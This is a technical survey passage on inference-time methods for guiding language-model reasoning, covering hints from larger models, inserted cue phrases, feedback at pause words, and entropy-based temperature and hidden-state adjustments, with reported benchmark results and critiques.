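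Longer hints are not reliably better. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), an instruction-tuned model received increasingly long parts of a reasoning trace. It solved 36% to 50% of the problems without a hint and another 23% to 33% with a partial trace. On 68% to 75% of the problems, however, the model switched between success and failure as the hint grew, so it could succeed with a short hint and fail with a longer one. Some of this may be chance, but it suggests that a few key steps matter more than the amount of text.

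### A few tokens from a stronger model

Hint-Practice Reasoning (HPR) pairs a small model with a larger one that writes only the hints. *Efficient Thought Space Exploration Through Strategic Intervention* (2025) bases this method on the idea that a small model goes wrong at only a few tokens. Li, Cai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a solution written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, found the places where the small model would have chosen a different token, and let it continue from each one. In their example, only 3 of 500 tokens led to a wrong answer.

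HPR inserts a hint only after the small model has finished a solution. The larger model reads the solution, and the system returns to the point where a hint looks most useful. The larger model then writes a hint of 32 tokens for a mathematics problem or 16 for a commonsense question, and the small model completes a new solution from there. The solutions form a tree, since each new one shares its beginning with an earlier one. After five solutions, a weighted vote picks the answer.

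To choose where to put the hint, HPR measures how much of the larger model's probability the tree leaves out. Let $N(z)$ be the set of tokens with which the existing solutions continue from position $z$, and let $P(s \mid z)$ be the larger model's probability for token $s$. The mismatch at that position, a KL divergence, simplifies to

$$g(z) = -\ln \sum_{s \in N(z)} P(s \mid z)$$

Suppose the small model wrote a token to which the larger model assigns a probability of 5%. The mismatch is 3.0. Adding a branch that starts with a token the larger model rates at 90% would raise the covered probability to 95% and reduce the mismatch to 0.05. HPR estimates this reduction for each candidate position, adjusts it for how probable the rest of each branch is, and multiplies it by the weight of the branch that contains the position. Here, the old branch would keep only about 5% of the weight after the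 split, so later hints would mostly build on the new one. HPR also uses these weights in the final vote.

The small model's own confidence plays only a minor role. HPR searches each new solution only up to the last of its three highest-entropy tokens.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the volume of the largest cone that fits inside a sphere of radius 1. The small model wrote $1^2 = r^2 + (h - r)^2$, and the larger model replaced the last $r$, which should have been the sphere's radius, 1. The small model then misjudged whether its value for the height was valid, and another hint steered it toward the right answer, $32\pi/81$.

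The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics and two commonsense benchmarks, with compute in trillions of operations per problem. The small model has 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the small model | 67.3% | 1.6 |
| Vote over 5 answers from the small model | 70.8% | 8.4 |
| Vote over 15 answers from the small model | 73.1% | 23.6 |
| HPR with a 14-billion-parameter hinter | 73.3% | 8.0 |
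| HPR with a 32-billion-parameter hinter | 74.5% | 12.8 |
| Vote over 5 answers from the 14-billion-parameter model | 82.2% | 45.2 |

The comparison leaves out an obvious baseline, a single answer from the larger model. One answer from this 14-billion-parameter model would take about a fifth of the compute for five (9 instead of 45.2), which is close to what HPR uses. Voting over five answers added about three points for the smaller models, so a single answer from the larger model would probably score around 79%, well above HPR. HPR makes more sense when few copies of the larger model are available, because the larger model writes only about 124 tokens per problem and one copy can serve many small models.

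Li and colleagues found that even very short hints helped. Results improved fastest as hints grew from one token to four, then more slowly up to 32. But the leading closed models cannot supply the hints, because HPR needs the larger model's token probabilities and currently requires the two models to share a vocabulary.

### Written feedback at the word "wait"

A hint can also be a comment on the reasoning so far. In *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system called Think-with-Me pauses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when it writes a word such as "wait", without using a confidence signal. Such words tend to start a new round of checking or exploration, so a comment there is less likely to interrupt a calculation. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges whether the reasoning is sound and whether it has reached a final answer, then writes a comment with an instruction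 to continue, stop, refine the work or change direction. The system allows about ten comments before it ends the reasoning.

The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to act on the comments. With both training and comments, its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 73.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.1% to 90.6% on MATH500. Both comparisons capped the context at about 8,000 tokens, which limited the original model's accuracy. With a context four times as long, the original model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 without comments.

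Without the training, the comments lowered accuracy to 33.8% on AIME 2024 and 75.2% on MATH500, although they raised it on science questions and programming. A developer therefore can't assume that an existing model will make good use of feedback. Placement also mattered, since accuracy on AIME 2024 was only 38.3% when Wang and colleagues paused the model at fixed lengths instead of at these words.

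Accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher when a better model wrote the comments: 63.3% with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 73.9% with the 72-billion-parameter model and 76.6% with Kimi K2. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 16.7% of these problems by itself, so it can't have been helping mainly by passing on its own answers. It may be easier for a model to judge a solution than to write one.

The system shortens the reasoning but does not clearly save compute. On AIME 2024, the commentator wrote an average of 389 tokens per problem across 3.8 comments. Because the commentator is about ten times the size of the model it helps, those tokens take about as much compute as 3,900 of the smaller model's. That is more than the smaller model's entire unassisted trace of about 3,400 tokens, not counting the compute for reading the trace. Human commentators wrote about 47 tokens per problem and spent 27 seconds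 on them. In a smaller comparison, accuracy with human comments was four points lower on AIME 2024 and almost six points higher on AIME 2025.

### Suggesting the next move

Some insertions are cues rather than hints in the strict sense, because they suggest what to do next but leave the content to the model. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) built a controller that inserts phrases such as "Okay, moving on" to push the reasoning forward and "So, putting it all together" to prompt a summary. Other, optional phrases prompt a check or a final answer. Other controllers insert one fixed word, but this one tries several phrases and keeps the most promising.

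When the first token of a new step has entropy above 0.3, the controller has the model write three versions of the step, one with no insertion and one after each of the two main phrases. The controller keeps the version with the best combined score for confidence and "reasoning depth", a measure of how much the model's token predictions change between earlier layers and the last one. Choosing by confidence alone could make the model repeat itself.

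On six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.8%, while its answers became half as long. The four models in the main comparison gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Including the rejected versions, Qwen3-8B with the controller used 77% as many tokens and 47% as much time on GPQA as it did without it, and 90% as many tokens and 75% as much time on MATH500.

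The entropy trigger contributed little to accuracy. When Yang and colleagues removed it and branched at every step, Qwen3-8B still scored 75.4%. Without the depth score, accuracy fell to 74.4%, about the same as with no controller, so choosing well between the versions mattered more than choosing when to create them. Adding the final-answer phrase to the options made the answers even shorter but cut average accuracy to 71.0% and GPQA accuracy from 58.6% to 46.5%.

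A hint can suggest that the model use code, which lets it calculate exactly. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted a sentence at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning that proposed solving the problem with several Python calls. This raised the share of problems on which the model used code from 50% to 90%. But the model often worked through a long calculation in text before running any code, and then checked the code's output in text too.

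To prevent this, they developed hint-engineering, which places further hints inside the trace. When the model began a long calculation, they inserted "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning" and opened a code block. When it began to recheck a result, they inserted "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". In one example, the two hints shortened the solution by about 5,000 tokens.

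Finding the right places for the hints was the hard part. The researchers tried to automate this with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but the placements were too imprecise, so they inserted the hints by hand in solutions to 30 competition problems and used those solutions as training data. The trained model needs a code interpreter when it runs, but no controller.

After training on the 30 examples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 77.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, up from 77.5%, and used about 30% fewer tokens. A further round of training on its own correct solutions, filtered to exclude the two wasteful patterns, raised the average to 81.3%. A model trained on 800 solutions with only the opening hint reached 81.8%, so placing the hints carefully saved tokens but did not improve accuracy.

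### Detecting trouble without fixing it

A controller can find the runs that need help and still fail to improve them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a student model ask a teacher model questions partway through mathematics problems. The students were three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B-Think. In most experiments the teacher was a copy of the student, so any benefit had to come from asking and answering the question rather than from greater knowledge.

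A classifier on the student's hidden state determined when the student consulted the teacher. At each checkpoint, the student generated several possible questions. For each question, the classifier used the hidden state before and after it to predict the chance of a correct final answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the controller sent the question with the highest prediction to the teacher, and the student rewrote its latest step with the teacher's answer in its context. In the most selective version, the controller checked only the steps that a separate grading model had scored poorly.

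In the table, a problem counts as already wrong if the student's majority answer over several plain runs was wrong. The last row covers only MATH500, while the others also include GSM8K and AIME 2024.

| When the student asked | Problems affected | Already wrong | Change in accuracy on affected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At poorly graded steps, if the classifier's lowest prediction was low | 14.0% | 51.4% | +0.2 points |
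| At regular intervals, if the classifier's lowest prediction was low | 29.4% | 29.7% | −1.3 points |
| At regular intervals, whatever the prediction | 98.7% | 21.1% | −0.4 points |

The selective trigger was much better than asking every time at finding problems the student was getting wrong, but it hardly improved accuracy because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the published breakdown, asking raised accuracy by an average of 7.4 points on problems the student had been getting wrong and lowered it by 7.4 points on those it had been getting right. A trigger therefore breaks even at a precision of 50%, and this one had a precision of 51.4%. Even a perfect trigger would have gained only 7.4 points on the problems where it fired.

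Accuracy fell most, by 13.8 points, on problems that the student had answered correctly in all five plain runs. Luo and colleagues suggest that asking a question implies doubt about the reasoning, which can lead the student to abandon a sound solution. In one group of 168 problems on which the student's answers were wrong and inconsistent, the prediction changed on 136, but accuracy rose by only 5.6 points.

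The teacher's answers often contained little that could correct the student. A keyword search classified 5.7% of its answers on MATH500 as corrections and 24.6% as confirmations, and most of the rest fit neither category. A stronger teacher, Qwen3-14B, helped the 1.7-billion-parameter student only slightly with the selective trigger. When it taught at regular intervals, the results were worse than when the student answered its own questions.

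On MATH500, selective questions increased Qwen3-4B's average output from 698 to 1,104 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. Asking at regular intervals used 4,885 tokens and resulted in 86.0% accuracy. By contrast, Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 91.2% to 97.0% with about 50% more tokens, so the balance between gains and losses may differ between models.

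### Prompting the model to call for help

A controller can also try to influence when the model calls a tool for help. Saxena and Upadhyay did this with the sentences of confidence and doubt described earlier, "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and kept everything before the sentence identical. These sentences shifted tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points across nine open-weight models.

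The researchers used 1,000 problems from each of two datasets. For StrategyQA, the tool was a web search. For MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two facts from supplied passages, it was a search for the most relevant passage. They recorded whether the model called the tool but never ran it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the calls would have improved the answers.

The models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, but the difference varied widely. On MuSiQue, the difference was 1.3 points for Gemma4-31B and 66.5 points for the much smaller Gemma4-E4B.

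The researchers judged whether the right decisions had changed by comparing each model's choices with its answers in a separate run without a tool. They counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a problem it had got wrong without it, or switched to answering on its own on a problem it had got right. In the median experiment, only 42% of the changes were appropriate. The median advantage over changing decisions at random was 2 points.

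The share of appropriate changes is below half because 72% of the changes were towards the tool, while the models could already solve most of the problems without it. If a model solves 63% of problems alone, sending a randomly chosen one to the tool is appropriate only 37% of the time. On MuSiQue, 58.2% of the changes for Qwen3-4B were appropriate, nearly 19 percentage points above random selection, while the share for Gemma4-E2B was about 8 points below random selection.

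The experiment inserted the same sentences on every problem, whereas a controller would insert sentences expressing doubt only when its confidence signal was low. A good signal could therefore lead to better decisions about when to call the tool than the experiment produced. But the results suggest that if the controller inserts doubt on the wrong problems, most models will often call the tool on those problems too.

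In one control experiment, a sentence meant to be neutral, "This is the answer I arrived at", usually had little effect, but it cut Qwen3-32B's tool use on StrategyQA by 31.4 points. In another, models were offered a free expert that would always return a correct answer, yet they still answered between 19% and 96% of the problems by themselves, depending on the model and dataset.

### When a suggestion can still change the outcome

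How strongly an inserted sentence affects the model also depends on when it is added. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b in a small text-based maze where the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model reasoned and then chose one of four directions. The researchers cut the reasoning short at 240 points, added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, and made it choose immediately.

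The table covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model eventually made without interference. Confidence here means the probability of that eventual move at the point of the cut.

| Confidence before the suggestion | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

Suggestions therefore had less effect when the model was confident. The rank correlation between confidence and switching was −0.42. But confidence also rises as the reasoning goes on, and after the researchers controlled for position in the trace, the correlation was only −0.18. Squaring these correlations suggests that confidence accounted for roughly 18% of the variation before the adjustment and 3% after it.

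The high switching rates also show how much damage a wrong hint could do. The suggestion was the model's second choice, whether or not it was a good move, and the model usually accepted it even when its first choice had a probability of around 90%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Making the model choose immediately probably exaggerates the effect, since it might have rejected a bad suggestion after more reasoning.

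Text also steered the model more effectively than the hidden-state edits Okcu and colleagues tried. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction.

In a larger set of 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier, so a controller that waited for that statement would often act too late. If reasoning about mathematics follows the same pattern, hints will have the most influence in the first half of a trace, where a low-confidence flag is also more likely to be a false alarm.

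## Changing the temperature when the model is uncertain

A controller can also change how the sampler picks the next token, without editing the text. It usually changes the temperature, but researchers disagree about whether to raise or lower it when the model is uncertain. Some raise it because several continuations may be sound, and more randomness lets the model try more of them. Others lower it because an uncertain model is more often wrong, and its unlikely tokens are worse choices than its most likely one. Like a cue, a temperature change adds no information, so it can only help with problems the model could already solve some of the time.

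### The four rules of entropix

The entropix sampler of 2024 has a different action for each combination of low and high entropy and varentropy. The blog post *Entropix* quotes the thresholds from the code:

| Entropy | Varentropy | Thresholds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Both below 0.1 | Take the most likely token |
| Low | High | Entropy below 5, varentropy above 5 | "Branch": sample at a raised temperature, up to 1.5 |
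| High | Low | Entropy above 3, varentropy below 0.1 | Insert a pause token, or sample at up to 1.5 if the last token was already a pause |
| High | High | Both above 5 | "Resample": sample at a temperature of at least 2, from a smaller set of top tokens |

Kellogg's *What is entropix doing?*, an early explanation of the project, described branching as following several paths until one seems to win, and resampling as starting over. In both cases, the quoted code instead draws one token at a raised temperature. Apart from the inserted pause, entropix therefore responded to uncertainty by sampling more randomly.

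The thresholds are also odd. Even if the code measures entropy in bits, a value of 5 corresponds to an even choice among 32 tokens, which is a high cutoff for low entropy. The four rules also leave a wide gap. The three-token example at temperature 1, with an entropy of 0.83 nats and a varentropy of 0.42, matches none of them. For tokens in the gap, entropix drew five candidates and kept the one with the best score, computed from entropy, varentropy and the model's attention.

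The only evidence at release was examples. In the one Kellogg discusses, a model with a billion parameters works out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, a comparison that much bigger models had gotten wrong. The project's README, *entropix*, described the sampler as unfinished and unstable. Its developer, who goes by xjdr, wrote that the first evaluation results "look incredible" but gave no numbers. There was no comparison of the same model with and without the four rules, so nobody could tell whether they helped. In a second post, *Why is entropix important?* (2024), Kellogg called the rules "a fairly crude set of heuristics". A later hobby project, *cybernetic entropy control*, replaced the switching rules with continuous feedback.

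### The case for more randomness

Entropy-based dynamic temperature, or EDT, replaces the four rules with one formula. Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, set the temperature for each token from its entropy $H$:

$$T = T_0 \cdot N^{\theta/H}, \qquad 0 < N < 1$$

They fix $N$ at 0.8. As the entropy approaches zero, the exponent grows and the temperature falls towards zero. As the entropy rises, the temperature approaches $T_0$ but never reaches it. The constant $\theta$ determines how quickly this happens. With $T_0 = 0.7$ and $\theta = 1$, the formula gives:

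| Entropy (nats) | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that an uncertain model can't guarantee a good choice anyway, so trying more options does little harm to quality. When the model is confident, they argue, a low temperature keeps the sampler away from the long tail of unlikely tokens. The table shows that EDT's main effect is to lower the temperature when the model is confident. The temperature hardly changes between entropies of 1 and 4 but drops sharply when entropy is below 0.5. With $T_0$ below 1, EDT sharpens the model's distribution at every token, and sharpens it least where the model is most uncertain.

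The tests provide little evidence about reasoning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B for summarisation, question answering and translation, and scored the outputs on a combination of diversity and similarity to reference texts. Compared with fixed temperatures, EDT improved the combined score by 0.1 to 0.6 points on three of four datasets and worsened it by 0.2 on the fourth. On a rescaled version of the score, EDT did better on all four. Diversity is a goal in these tasks, but varied wrong answers are of no use in a mathematics problem with one right answer.

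The best-known evidence from reasoning is the two-temperature test described earlier. Wang and colleagues varied Qwen3-8B's temperature separately for forking tokens (the 20% with the highest entropy) and for the rest. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens hurt AIME scores, and the researchers report that raising it moderately improved them measurably. They published the scores only as curves, without a table or error bars, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

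Each curve varies one temperature and holds the other at 1, but Qwen3 models are usually run at about 0.6. When the temperature of the forking tokens was varied, the other 80% of tokens were therefore sampled at a higher temperature than usual. The test shows that the two groups of tokens respond differently to temperature, but not that raising the temperature for forking tokens improves on the recommended settings.

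Two papers from 2026 used training to set the temperatures instead. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), a policy learned by reinforcement learning gave higher temperatures to uncertain stretches of multi-step reasoning and lower ones to calculations, recalled facts and final answers. It beat fixed temperatures and hand-written adaptive rules on mathematics benchmarks. The policy learned this pattern without being programmed to, which independently supports the idea that forks and calculations need different temperatures.

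Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, trained a small network to pick a temperature for every token, without changing the language model. They trained it using only whether the final answer was right. On MATH, the network improved single-attempt accuracy by up to 10.2% over the best fixed strategy under the same token limit. A simpler version, which chose one sampling strategy per problem, gained 2% to 3%.

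The network received the model's hidden state and the number of tokens left before the limit, so it could learn to use higher temperatures early and lower ones as the limit approached. Because it had this extra information, the larger figure doesn't show that entropy rules are worse. Training was unstable until Su and colleagues dropped problems with very sparse rewards and ignored tokens whose top candidate already had a probability above 95%.

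### The case for caution

Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*. They say a distribution may be flat because the text has many valid continuations or because the model doesn't know what comes next. Sampling widely is harmless in the first case, but in the second it means choosing among mostly wrong tokens. They argue that very low confidence in reasoning tasks usually has the second cause.

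Their first evidence comes from reference solutions. At each position, they gave a model the correct text so far and recorded how it ranked the actual next token. When a small Qwen2.5 model gave its top token a probability above 80%, that token matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matched 3.9% of the time. As confidence fell, the top token matched less often, and tokens further down the ranking seldom matched at any confidence level.

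This measure is biased against forks because it counts any token that differs from the reference solution as wrong, even if that token begins an equally good route. If "since", "because" and "as" would all work, it counts two of them as errors. Both sides would therefore predict low measured correctness at uncertain tokens.

A second experiment avoids the problem because it grades final answers. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, except where the probability of the top token fell within a chosen band, where they sampled freely. They then took a majority vote over many attempts. Sampling where the top token had a probability of 30% to 60% helped most. Sampling in the lowest band brought no gain and few new answers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Their calibration data for GSM8K had almost no tokens in that band, so sampling only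 there is practically the same as greedy decoding.

They also found that solutions with more low-confidence tokens were less likely to be correct. Problem difficulty could explain this, because hard problems cause both uncertainty and wrong answers.

The method that follows from the argument is called Greedy-Threshold. If the top token has a probability below 30%, the sampler takes it, and otherwise it samples as usual. The results for GPT-OSS-20B at temperature 1, the recommended setting for that model, are the most relevant to long reasoning:

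| Benchmark | Measure | Ordinary sampling | Greedy-Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Share of attempts correct | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| AIME 2024 | Majority vote over 32 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Share of attempts correct | 56.1% | 59.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Majority vote over 32 | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Accuracy on single attempts rose by 6.5 and 3.8 points. Accuracy under voting barely changed, and the 1.1-point gain on AIME 2025 is one extra problem solved in one of three runs. The number of different answers per problem fell by one to two, so the method removed some wrong answers that were already losing the vote.

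On GSM8K, the effect nearly disappeared in larger models. In a vote over 32 answers at temperature 1, Greedy-Threshold added 2.0 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 points for the one with 1.5 billion. For the models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the change was between −0.2 and +0.3 points. Larger models are rarely unsure enough on these problems for the rule to apply.

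Cautious sampling did less well on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, where Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight programs passed the tests. Greedy-Threshold raised the smallest model's score from 41.6% to 44.0%, while min-p reached 51.1%. Min-p removes tokens far less likely than the top one, so it keeps more candidates when the model is unsure. The resulting variety is more useful when only one attempt has to succeed than when the answer is chosen by vote.

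### How far the two sides really disagree

The two camps mostly describe different tokens. Wang and colleagues class a token as high-entropy if its entropy is at least 0.672 nats, so an even split between two candidates qualifies, at 0.693 nats. Greedy-Threshold would not act on that split, because each candidate has a probability of 50% and the rule acts only when no candidate reaches 30%. That requires at least four candidates and an entropy of at least 1.31 nats.

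A choice between two or three good continuations therefore falls in the 30% to 60% range, where Li and colleagues found sampling most useful. The two-temperature test also supports keeping randomness there. The methods differ mainly on the rarer tokens where no continuation stands out, for which EDT uses its highest temperature and Greedy-Threshold uses no randomness.

Li and colleagues combined the two methods, using EDT to set the temperature and Greedy-Threshold to override it when confidence fell below 30%. For three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, adding the override changed voting accuracy on GSM8K by at most 0.3 points in either direction. At least on easy arithmetic, the sampling method used at the most uncertain tokens hardly matters if sampling is reasonably conservative elsewhere.

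### Cooling the confident tokens

Researchers have argued less about the temperature at confident tokens, but these tokens are far more common than uncertain ones. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 99.9% and one wrong digit 0.1%, and a trace contains 4,000 such tokens. At temperature 1, the sampler will pick the wrong digit about 4 times. At 1.5 it will do so about 40 times, and at 0.6 about once in 25 traces. Such errors are probably why Qwen3-8B could start writing nonsense when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature at low-entropy tokens.

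*ReSET* found the same weakness at digits and operators in models quantised to four bits. In the paper's example, the correct word, "three", is still the most likely token, but "four" has become likely enough to be sampled occasionally, and the rest of the solution then builds on the mistake. Greedy decoding would avoid these errors, but it tends to lower the accuracy of reasoning models.

The researchers first tried the same kind of two-temperature rule, with a threshold of about 0.6. Below the threshold, lowering the temperature consistently raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems. Above it, changing the temperature had little effect, though a moderate increase helped somewhat.

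A fixed threshold misses some of the tokens that need cooling, because entropy rises and falls over whole steps. In a step where the model is struggling, even a digit has higher entropy than usual. Say the average entropy in such a step is 0.9 and a digit has 0.75. The fixed rule treats the digit as a fork and leaves it hot, although it is more certain than its neighbours. ReSET therefore moves the threshold:

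$$\tau_t = \begin{cases} \tau_0 & \text{if } \hat{H}_{\text{step}} \le \bar{H} \\ \hat{H}_{\text{step}} & \text{if } \hat{H}_{\text{step}} > \bar{H} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of the trace so far, and $\hat{H}_{\text{step}}$ estimates the average for the current step. In a confident step, the fixed threshold $\tau_0$ applies. In an uncertain step, the threshold rises to the step's average, 0.9 in the example, and the sampler lowers the temperature for the digit. For the first 32 tokens of a step, the estimate is the average over the latest 32 tokens, including some from the previous step. After that, it is the average within the current step.

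The table gives accuracy on 120 AIME problems, averaged over five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and eight runs each.

| Model and sampling rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 65.1% |
| Four bits, temperature 0.6 throughout | 59.9% |
| Four bits, fixed entropy threshold | 60.9% |
| Four bits, threshold from a sliding window | 60.8% |
| Four bits, every token cooled in confident steps | 60.6% |
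| Four bits, ReSET | 62.5% |

ReSET recovered half of the accuracy lost to quantisation, compared with about a fifth or less for the simpler rules. It beat the fixed and sliding-window thresholds on every model. Average gains were smaller on GPQA (1.3 points) and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (1.0 point), and the 7-billion-parameter model lost about a point on both. The extra computation increases the time per token by about 1.5%.

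The full method also raises the temperature at uncertain tokens, from 0.6 towards 1.0. This improved accuracy on all five models, a better result for exploration than the first experiment suggested. The paper's explanation is that quantisation had concentrated the probability at words such as "Alternatively" on too few candidates, and the higher temperature restored some of the lost variety. If so, a full-precision model would have less to gain. The main experiments don't test this because they apply ReSET only to quantised models, although the quantised Qwen3-32B with ReSET did score 1.7 points higher than the full-precision version.

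*TempQuant* (2026) learns temperature and top-p settings that bring a quantised model's token probabilities close to those of the full-precision original. Comparison with the original, rather than a choice made by hand, determines where to raise or lower the temperature. The method works only when a better version of the same model is available to match.

### Comparing with a well-chosen fixed temperature

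Any adaptive rule has a simple rival, which is to pick a better temperature and leave it there. The appendix to *Sample Smart, Not Hard* contains the numbers for this comparison. They are majority votes on GSM8K by the two smallest Qwen2.5 models:

| Sampling | 0.5B, 8 answers | 0.5B, 32 answers | 1.5B, 8 answers | 1.5B, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 30.2% | 38.6% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
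| Temperature 1 with Greedy-Threshold | 31.2% | 40.6% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| EDT with $T_0 = 0.7$ | 40.2% | 46.7% | 74.9% | 77.0% |
| Temperature 0.6 | 40.7% | 46.9% | 73.7% | 76.9% |
| Temperature 0.6 with Greedy-Threshold | 41.2% | 47.2% | 74.3% | 77.1% |

EDT gains 10 points over temperature 1 for the smallest model, but a fixed temperature of 0.6 gains slightly more. For the larger model, EDT beats the fixed temperature by about a point with 8 answers and ties it with 32, although another table in the paper gives EDT's score with 32 answers as 78.9%. At temperature 0.6, Greedy-Threshold (with its cut-off lowered to 10%) adds 0.2 to 0.6 points. Most of these rules' gain over temperature 1 comes from lowering the temperature, which a fixed setting does without any confidence signal.

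Li and colleagues point out that this fits their thesis, since a lower temperature also keeps the sampler away from unlikely tokens. That is a fair argument about why caution works, but a comparison against temperature 1 is of little use to someone deciding whether to build a controller unless they would otherwise use that setting. They would for GPT-OSS-20B, but the AIME results for that model don't include a lower fixed temperature either.

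Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared fixed and varied temperatures more thoroughly, though they varied the temperature between whole answers rather than between tokens. They looked for the best way to spread $K$ attempts at a problem over different temperatures, counting the problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. They tested four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

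Almost every question had a single best temperature, and the success rate dropped as the temperature moved away from it. The best temperature was zero for some questions. For others, which the model failed at zero, it was just above zero, so a little randomness was enough to get the model off a wrong path. The best mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of $K$, but most of that advantage disappeared once Orly and colleagues tuned the fixed temperature to the number of attempts.

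The reason is easiest to see with two questions that need different temperatures. Let each be solved with probability $P_E$ per attempt at its own best temperature, almost never at the other's, and with probability $P_C$ at a compromise between them. Splitting the attempts leaves each question with $K/2$ useful ones. For small probabilities, the chances of failing are approximately

$$e^{-K P_E/2} \quad \text{when split, and} \quad e^{-K P_C} \quad \text{at the compromise}$$

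Splitting is therefore better only if $P_E$ is more than twice $P_C$. For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of success at the best temperature and 1.2% at the compromise, making all 100 attempts at the compromise solves a question with probability 70%, while splitting them gives 64%. For most questions, the success rate changes little over a fairly wide range of temperatures, so a compromise rarely halves it.

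This argument doesn't apply directly to a controller, which changes the temperature within one answer. It can raise the temperature at forks without giving up attempts at the low temperature that suits digits. The learned policies suggest that the best temperature varies more sharply between tokens than between whole questions. A controller should still be compared with a fixed temperature tuned for the number of answers the system will draw. The best threshold can also depend on that number. In one search on GSM8K, the best threshold for Greedy-Threshold was 0.6 with 32 answers and 0.3 with 128, so a rule tuned for a large vote may be too loose for a single answer.

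### SRGen: correcting the token instead of reheating it

Temperature can't change which token is the most likely. If the model's first choice at a fork is wrong, cooling makes the mistake more certain, and heating spreads the probability over good and bad alternatives alike. SRGen takes a different approach at the entropy spikes that its rolling threshold detects. It computes a small vector $\delta$ and adds it to the hidden state $h$ just before the final layer $W$ turns that state into logits:

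$$z' = W(h + \delta)$$

This can raise one token and lower another. The vector starts at zero, and the system adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$L(\delta) = -(1-\lambda)\sum_{i<t-1} \ln p(y_{i+1} \mid y_{\le i}, \delta) \;+\; \lambda\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, \delta)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the model would have predicted the text it has already written if the same vector had been applied at every earlier position. The second term is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. On its own, the entropy term could push the model towards common but empty words, so the first term penalises vectors that don't suit the context. The correction changes only the next token.

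Mu and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising entropy subject to a limit on the first term. An equivalence of this kind holds for any weighted sum of two losses. It explains what $\lambda$ does, but it gives no reason to expect the higher-confidence token to be the right one.

In one example, the task is to find $N$ given that the first $N$ positive odd numbers sum to 121. Without SRGen, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began by restating the problem with "even" in place of "odd" and a different total, then answered 10. With SRGen, it wrote "odd" at that point and got 11. Both runs used greedy decoding, so a change of temperature could not have caused the difference. On MATH500, also with greedy decoding, SRGen raised this model's accuracy from 63.8% to 69.4%. SLOT, a related method that computes one vector from the prompt and keeps it for the whole answer, reached 64.2%, so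 correcting at spikes in uncertainty helped more than applying the same vector throughout.

In the main tests, at temperature 0.6, Qwen3-32B gained six points on AIME 2024 with SRGen, or nine more correct answers out of 150. Chance could produce a gain of that size, but other results make this explanation less likely. The same model gained 5.3 points on AIME 2025 and 4.7 on HMMT 2025, and SRGen improved the average score in all 24 combinations of four models and six benchmarks, though sometimes by less than a point.

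It is less clear that lower entropy causes the improvement. Mu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on the first 100 problems of MATH500 and found substantial gains even at zero, where the entropy term vanishes. Small values such as 0.05 gave the best results. The other term is a sum over all the earlier text, so in a long trace it can far outweigh the entropy term. SRGen may therefore work largely by tuning the model to its own recent context when it is uncertain. This would help explain why SRGen can succeed at words such as "so", "but" and "maybe", which are among those its trigger selects most often, even though simply lowering the temperature at the forks hurt Qwen3-8B.

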